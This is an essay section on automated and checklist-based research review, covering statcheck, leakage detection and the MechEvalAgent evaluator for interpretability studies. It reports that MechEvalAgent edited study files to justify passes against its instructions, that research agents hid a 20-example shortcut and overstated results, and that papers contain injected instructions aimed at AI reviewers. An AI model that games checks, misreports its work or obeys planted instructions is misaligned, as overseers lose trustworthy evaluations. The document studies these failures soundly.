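Checklist items that require judgement are harder to assess consistently. In the ARRIVE trial, trained assessors agreed very well on whether a paper's title named the species (Cohen's kappa was 0.90). They agreed slightly less often than chance would predict on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one test (−0.03). The unit of analysis is what counts as one independent observation, such as a mouse or a cage of mice, and getting it wrong can invalidate a result. Coders have also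 struggled to agree on what an interpretability experiment measured, which is a similar question.

Training helps assessors apply such items, but only 47 of the 360 people who registered for the ARRIVE trial completed the training. To complete it, they had to match at least 80% of the expert answers on three practice papers in a row. Judging whether an intervention activated a pathway that the network doesn't normally use would take more specialised knowledge than answering most of the ARRIVE questions.

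Authors may also give a wrong answer that they believe is right. An author who left out the sample size will notice when filling in a form that requires it, but the invented beginner with the "uncertainty direction" would probably answer "yes" if asked whether the experiments supported the conclusion. This is another reason to ask for specific results, such as the effect of removing the direction.

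A trial in interpretability could measure the third outcome directly, because researchers can build small networks whose mechanisms they know. Participants would study these networks with or without a checklist, and graders would compare their conclusions with the known answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends measuring participants' expertise first, so that the groups can be balanced, and scoring both groups by the same standards. The trial would need almost 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of wrong conclusions from 50% to 40%. A smaller trial could reliably detect only a larger benefit, and results from small networks might not carry over to large ones.

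Enforcement most plausibly explains why the Nature journals did better than PLOS ONE, where nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. The evidence is indirect, since the Nature study's researchers never saw the completed checklists and don't know how strictly editors applied them. But Hair and colleagues cite earlier work in which checking papers against guidelines during peer review improved reporting. Checking takes time, and even without it, manuscripts in the ARRIVE group spent a median of nine days in the editorial office instead of six. Software could do some of the checking. The program statcheck recalculates reported p-values, and NeurIPS tried a language-model assistant for its checklist in 2024.

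## Tests of linters and language-model reviewers

An automated check costs little to run, so a journal could use it on every submission and a beginner on every draft. Its value depends on the share of mistakes it catches and how often it flags sound work. Researchers have measured both for a few tools, but mostly on errors that are easier to define than a category error.

### Recalculating p-values

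The program statcheck searches an article for statistical test results and recalculates each p-value from the reported test statistic and degrees of freedom. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, gives the example "F(1,23)=4.5, p=.23". The recalculated p-value is 0.045, so statcheck flags the result. It also warns that the error changes the conclusion, because only the recalculated value is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

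Statcheck's developers and their colleagues tested it in *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (Nuijten, van Assen and colleagues, 2017). They found that it caught between 85.3% and 100% of inconsistent results, depending on the settings and assumptions, and correctly passed between 96.0% and 100% of consistent ones.

Schmidt had already criticised statcheck in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), and in a 2017 postscript used the same team's data to reach a much lower figure. Of 1,120 test results, statcheck correctly flagged 29 as inconsistent, wrongly flagged 19 and missed an estimated 27 inconsistent ones. By this count, it caught 52% of the inconsistent results (29 of 56), and 60% of its flags (29 of 48) were correct.

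The two sides seem to disagree mainly about what to count. Statcheck failed to recognise 435 of the results, and Schmidt's estimate allows for errors among these. If 22 of the 27 missed errors were in results it could not read, statcheck caught 29 of the 34 errors in results it could read, or 85.3%, which is the bottom of the developers' range. An author can use that figure to judge how well the program checks a result it has read, but someone who wants to know whether an article without flags is free of errors needs Schmidt's figure.

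A check that passes 96% of consistent results can still raise many false flags when inconsistent results are rare. About 5% of the results in these data were inconsistent, or 50 in every 1,000 readable results. At the lower end of the developers' figures, statcheck would flag 43 of those 50 and 38 of the 950 consistent results, so almost half of its flags would be wrong.

Böschen tested statcheck on 187 short text strings and found that it is very sensitive to format. It can read a t-test result when a comma precedes the p-value, but not when a semicolon does or when an effect size comes between the two. It can also mistake R², a measure of how well a model fits, for a different statistic. *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* describes an earlier screening of 39,717 articles, in which statcheck found something to check in only 42%. Böschen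 concludes that people should not use statcheck to look for errors.

A check can be useful without being complete. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) compared two psychology journals that adopted statcheck with two similar journals that did not, using more than 7,000 articles. Inconsistencies fell considerably more steeply in the journals that adopted it. The study was not randomised, and authors could in principle remove a flag by retyping a result in a form that statcheck can't read. Still, the study measured errors in the results, while most of the checklist studies measured only whether authors reported something.

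The program checks only whether the numbers are consistent with one another. Böschen points out that it will confirm a p-value that the author should have corrected for multiple tests. The dead salmon study could have passed, since each p-value may have been correct for its own test.

### Finding leaked test data

*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) introduces a program that finds data leakage, which occurs when information about the test data influences training. The program uses static analysis, meaning that it reads code without running it. The paper's example starts with 200 samples of random numbers and random labels, so no model should be right more than about half the time. The code picks the 25 of 10,000 features that best match the labels, and only then sets some samples aside for testing. The model scores 76% because the code used the test samples'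 labels to choose the features.

Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake. For example, they might use all their sentences to choose the SAE latent that best predicts a concept, then report its accuracy on some of those sentences.

The program follows each dataset through the code and looks for operations that combine rows, such as computing an average or ranking features. If one of these combines training and test rows and the result feeds into training, the program raises a warning. It treats operations that handle one row at a time, such as replacing a missing value with zero, as harmless. It also warns if the same rows appear in both the training and test sets, or if the code repeatedly evaluates models on the same test data and has no other test data in reserve.

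Yang and colleagues compared the program's warnings with their own reading of 100 notebooks, which are files that mix code with its results. The program could process 94 of them. Of its 41 warnings, 40 were right, but it missed 19 of 59 real problems. The first person to label the notebooks by hand also made mistakes, getting seven of them wrong.

Yang and colleagues then ran the program on 107,603 public notebooks, which took just over three seconds each on average, and it flagged 29.6% of them. The true share is probably higher, since the program misses about a third of problems and the hand-labelled sample had leakage in 40 of 100 notebooks. The program flagged 33.0% of notebooks that mentioned homework or assignments and 16.2% of those that called themselves tutorials. Few studies compare beginners with more experienced people, and this one relies on keywords to tell them apart. In the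 notebooks they tried, leakage often changed the accuracy only slightly.

The program does not check for unintended features that reveal the labels, because finding them requires understanding what the data mean. The probe behind the invented "uncertainty direction" may only detect hedging words, but the program would pass it because its training and test sentences are separate.

### What a linter could decide about interpretability code

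A linter for interpretability could use similar rules. The ones below are new and untested.

| Pattern in the code | What a linter could report | What it could not decide |
|---|---|---|
| A steering script that never creates a random vector | There is no random baseline | Whether a baseline that the author adds is a fair one |
| A slice such as `examples[:20]` before scoring | The score covers only the first 20 examples | Whether the order of the file matters |
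| The same sentences used to fit and to score a probe | There is no held-out set | Whether new sentences would differ enough to test the claim |
| One fixed seed and no loop over others | The result comes from one run | Whether other seeds would change the conclusion |
| Activations averaged over every position | The average includes the first token | Whether this distorts the result in this model |

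A single guideline can need several kinds of check. Lan and colleagues recommend running a method on null baselines and verifying that the results get worse. A linter can detect whether the code loads a randomised network, but someone has to run the code to compare the results. Deciding whether the control suits the claim takes knowledge of the field. For example, a random rotation of the activations would satisfy a rule requiring a control but can't test an ordinary linear probe.

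A linter of this kind would also raise false alarms, for example when the researcher had run the baseline from another file or used the slice only to check that the code works. It would also need a lot of upkeep. Yang and colleagues had to specify what the functions in each library do, and 6 of their program's 19 misses came from libraries it didn't support. Interpretability researchers often write their own code for intervening on a network, and that code would be harder for a linter to recognise.

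Even so, the rule about slices would have caught a real mistake. A research agent studied how a model completes acronyms and reported a score of 0.66 for the circuit it found. It had used only the first 20 examples and did not mention this in its report. The full dataset gave a score of 0.72, so the shortcut happened to make the circuit look worse. The human expert who assessed the study found nothing wrong with the score, but another AI agent found the discrepancy by repeating the experiment.

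### An agent that repeats the experiments

That second agent was MechEvalAgent, which Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues describe in *The Story is Not the Science*. They built it on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gave it each study's plan, report, code and data. It marks each item on a checklist as a pass or a fail, under three headings:

- Coherence covers whether the conclusions match the results and the code matches the plan. It also covers the size of the effects, the reasons for key choices and the reporting of uncertainty. For studies by AI agents, it includes whether the agent followed its instructions.
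- Reproducibility covers whether the code runs and computes what it should. A fresh session of the model then repeats the experiments without seeing the report, and another agent compares the results, allowing a deviation of 5%.
- Generalisability covers whether the finding holds on a new model and on new data, and whether any new method works on a similar task. The agent has up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset.

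The test covered 30 studies. In ten, AI agents repeated published research, such as the work on the indirect-object circuit. In another ten, AI agents addressed open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The other ten were human projects, including ROME. Three of the paper's authors served as the human experts, one per study. They used the same checklists and took 2.2 hours per study on average. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for an agent's study and about an hour for a human one. It assessed every study three times, and an item counted as failed if it failed in any run.

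MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of items. It caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts found and reported 51 others.

In one of the serious failures, a research agent tried to reproduce the indirect-object circuit and wrote that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis. When it ran its circuit alone, the logit difference was −4.2% of the full model's, so the circuit gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the right one. Wang and colleagues' published circuit kept 87% of the full model's difference. The agent may have relied on its memory of the published answer. MechEvalAgent identified the contradiction, while the human expert wrote only that the justification was insufficient.

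Another research agent claimed to have found a circuit for handling unanswerable questions. In its own results, ablating this circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of a random ablation. A linter that checked for a random baseline would have passed this study, because the agent had run the right comparison and then drawn a conclusion that contradicted it.

The human experts caught 20 failures that MechEvalAgent missed. In a study of how a model handles instructions in several languages, the research agent gave a neuron a support value of +0.13 for the whole task. An expert noticed that the value came from translation alone, so the agent had generalised from one part of the task to all of it. The experts also made mistakes. One objected that a research agent had switched to GPT-2 Medium without giving a reason, but the code would switch only if the first model failed to load.

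### How much the agreement shows

Agreement above 80% is weak evidence that a program can find faults, because most items pass. Across the 30 studies, the checklists contain about 620 items, excluding one that applies only to studies with a demonstration. If each of the 87 failures the experts found is one item, the experts passed about 86% of the items. A program that passed every item would therefore agree with them about 86% of the time without finding any faults.

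The counts of failures are more informative. MechEvalAgent and the experts agreed on 67 failures, MechEvalAgent alone reported another 51, and the experts alone reported another 20. Cohen's kappa is roughly 0.6, slightly above the highest of the four values for the human coders in Lin and Liu's audit, though the tasks were different. This suggests that MechEvalAgent found much of what the experts found.

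Bai and colleagues also tested two weaker versions of MechEvalAgent, one that saw only the report and one that could read the code but not run it. Their agreement with the experts fell to about 45%, far below what a program would achieve by passing every item. The weaker versions failed too many items, partly because nobody can confirm from a report that code runs. This is good evidence that an evaluator has to run code to judge whether a study can be reproduced, but weaker evidence about conceptual mistakes, because even the full version judges the coherence items without running code.

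The experts' answers may also be wrong. Only one expert assessed each study, so the test could not measure how often two experts would agree. The paper describes the 51 extra failures as issues that humans missed, but some of the disagreements were about what an item meant. On redundant code, MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts in only 30% to 40% of studies, because it objected to repeated blocks of code that they accepted. The number of extra issues also depends on the counting method, since an appendix gives an average of 4.57 per study, which would be 137 in all rather than 51. The experts gave MechEvalAgent's explanations more than 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they had helped to write the paper.

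If every reported failure were real, and the experts and MechEvalAgent had found them independently, the overlap would show how many they both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way:

$$N \approx \frac{87 \times 118}{67} \approx 153.$$

Here 118 is MechEvalAgent's total. Together, the experts and MechEvalAgent reported 138 failures, so by this estimate about 15 went undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because both used the same checklist and would tend to overlook the same things. The estimate also leaves out any mistake that the checklist doesn't cover.

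In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and monitored changes with version control. It still sometimes altered code that it was supposed to copy exactly, and it tended to choose "pass" when an item was ambiguous. Users of such an evaluator should therefore log its actions, as they would a research agent's.

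Most items on the checklist test whether a study runs, can be repeated and matches its own description. The item on statistical uncertainty had the highest failure rate, at 80% of studies. A few items could expose a category error, including those that check whether each conclusion has adequate support and whether tests confirm the role given to each part of a circuit. The checklist has no item for a null control, a rival explanation or a check of the route that the network ordinarily uses. All three are in the ten-item list proposed earlier.

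The "uncertainty direction" study could do well on this checklist. Its code runs, a second run would again give an accuracy of about 95%, and the same probe would probably work on another model. The study would fail the item on statistical uncertainty unless the beginner added error bars, which would not fix the claim. To catch the conceptual mistake, MechEvalAgent would have to flag, under the item on justification, that no experiment shows that the model's hedging depends on the direction.

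### How false alarms add up

A long checklist can raise false alarms about most papers even if each item is fairly reliable. Suppose that a reviewer wrongly fails a sound item 5% of the time, and that its mistakes on different items are independent. On a checklist of 20 items, the chance that a flawless paper fails at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

Bai and colleagues failed an item if any of three runs failed it. This rule catches more real faults but also raises more false alarms. If the runs are independent, the false-alarm rate for each item rises from 5% to $1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$. The table uses an assumed 60% chance that a single run catches a real fault.

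| An item fails if | Sound items that fail | Flawless papers with at least one failure | Real faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single run fails it | 5% | 64% | 60% |
| Any of three runs fails it | 14% | 95% | 94% |
| At least two of three runs fail it | 0.7% | 14% | 65% |

With these numbers, requiring two of the three runs to agree is better than a single run in every column. MechEvalAgent's agreement with the experts also rose to 89.4% when Bai and colleagues decided each item by majority vote. But runs of the same model are not independent. On most items, all three of MechEvalAgent's runs gave the same answer for more than 90% of studies, so real differences between the rules would be smaller than in the table. Voting also won't help if a model misunderstands an item the same way each time.

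The best rule depends on how much harm false alarms and missed mistakes do. A researcher checking a draft can dismiss a false alarm in a minute or two, so it makes sense to look at anything that any run reports. A conference that rejected papers automatically would need a much stricter rule. Suppose that one paper in ten mistakes a correlate for a mechanism, and that a reviewer flags 60% of these papers and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 1,000 papers, it would flag 60 correctly and 45 wrongly, so someone who knows the field would have to read all 105.

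### Help for authors and tests with known errors

Authors can also use a language model to check a paper before submitting it. In a 2024 NeurIPS experiment, volunteers submitted 234 papers to an assistant that compared each paper with its authors' answers to the conference's checklist. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg et al., 2024) reports that more than 70% of the authors who answered a survey found the assistant useful, and about 70% said they would revise their paper or their answers. The most common complaints were that it was inaccurate or too strict. These are the opinions of volunteers, so they don't show how many errors the assistant found or missed.

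Authors could also game it by inventing justifications for their checklist answers, which Goldberg and colleagues found could raise a paper's score without any change to the research. *The Story is Not the Science* mentions a cruder trick, inserting instructions to AI reviewers into papers. An evaluator that runs the code should be harder to fool with invented justifications, since it can check whether an experiment the paper describes exists.

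A benchmark of known errors measures detection more directly. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son et al., 2025) collected 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched known errors. Models have improved a lot since then, so these figures are probably out of date. Some of the other problems o3 reported may also have been real errors, because any benchmark built from corrections can only include mistakes that somebody has already found.

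Researchers could plant conceptual mistakes in interpretability papers themselves. They could take a sound study that claims only that a property is decodable, and write a second version that claims the model uses the property. Each reviewer would see one version without knowing which. Researchers would use the altered versions to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch, and the originals to measure how often reviewers object to sound work. The study by Kirgis and colleagues had no sound papers for measuring such false objections.

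### Judging proposals before the research begins

A reviewer with good judgement could save a beginner more time by rejecting a bad idea than by finding fault with the finished paper. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and came from researchers who were strongly confident.

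Other researchers would agree with the benchmark's preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5 runs from about 50% to 70%, so its result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

Almost all the models Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

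*TASTE* may underrate the models. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. The researchers had also been able to discuss the proposals with a colleague. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The 24 experts in *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark that compares models with experts on experimental research, had more preparation, as they were each paid to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting a task. *TASTE* also treats the researchers' preferences as correct, without testing whether the projects they preferred would have succeeded.

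Models have done better on another test of research judgement. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on choices that come up during research and engineering projects, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, with 59.7%. That number is similar to Fable 5's score on TASTE, but it is a much better result because a model gets credit only if it picks the right option both times when the two options are shown in each order. Guessing separately each time would score 25%.

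In TASTE, a model must judge a whole project from its description, with no experimental results to learn from. An evaluator like MechEvalAgent can test whether code runs and whether its numbers can be reproduced, but it has no comparable test of whether a conclusion follows from those numbers.
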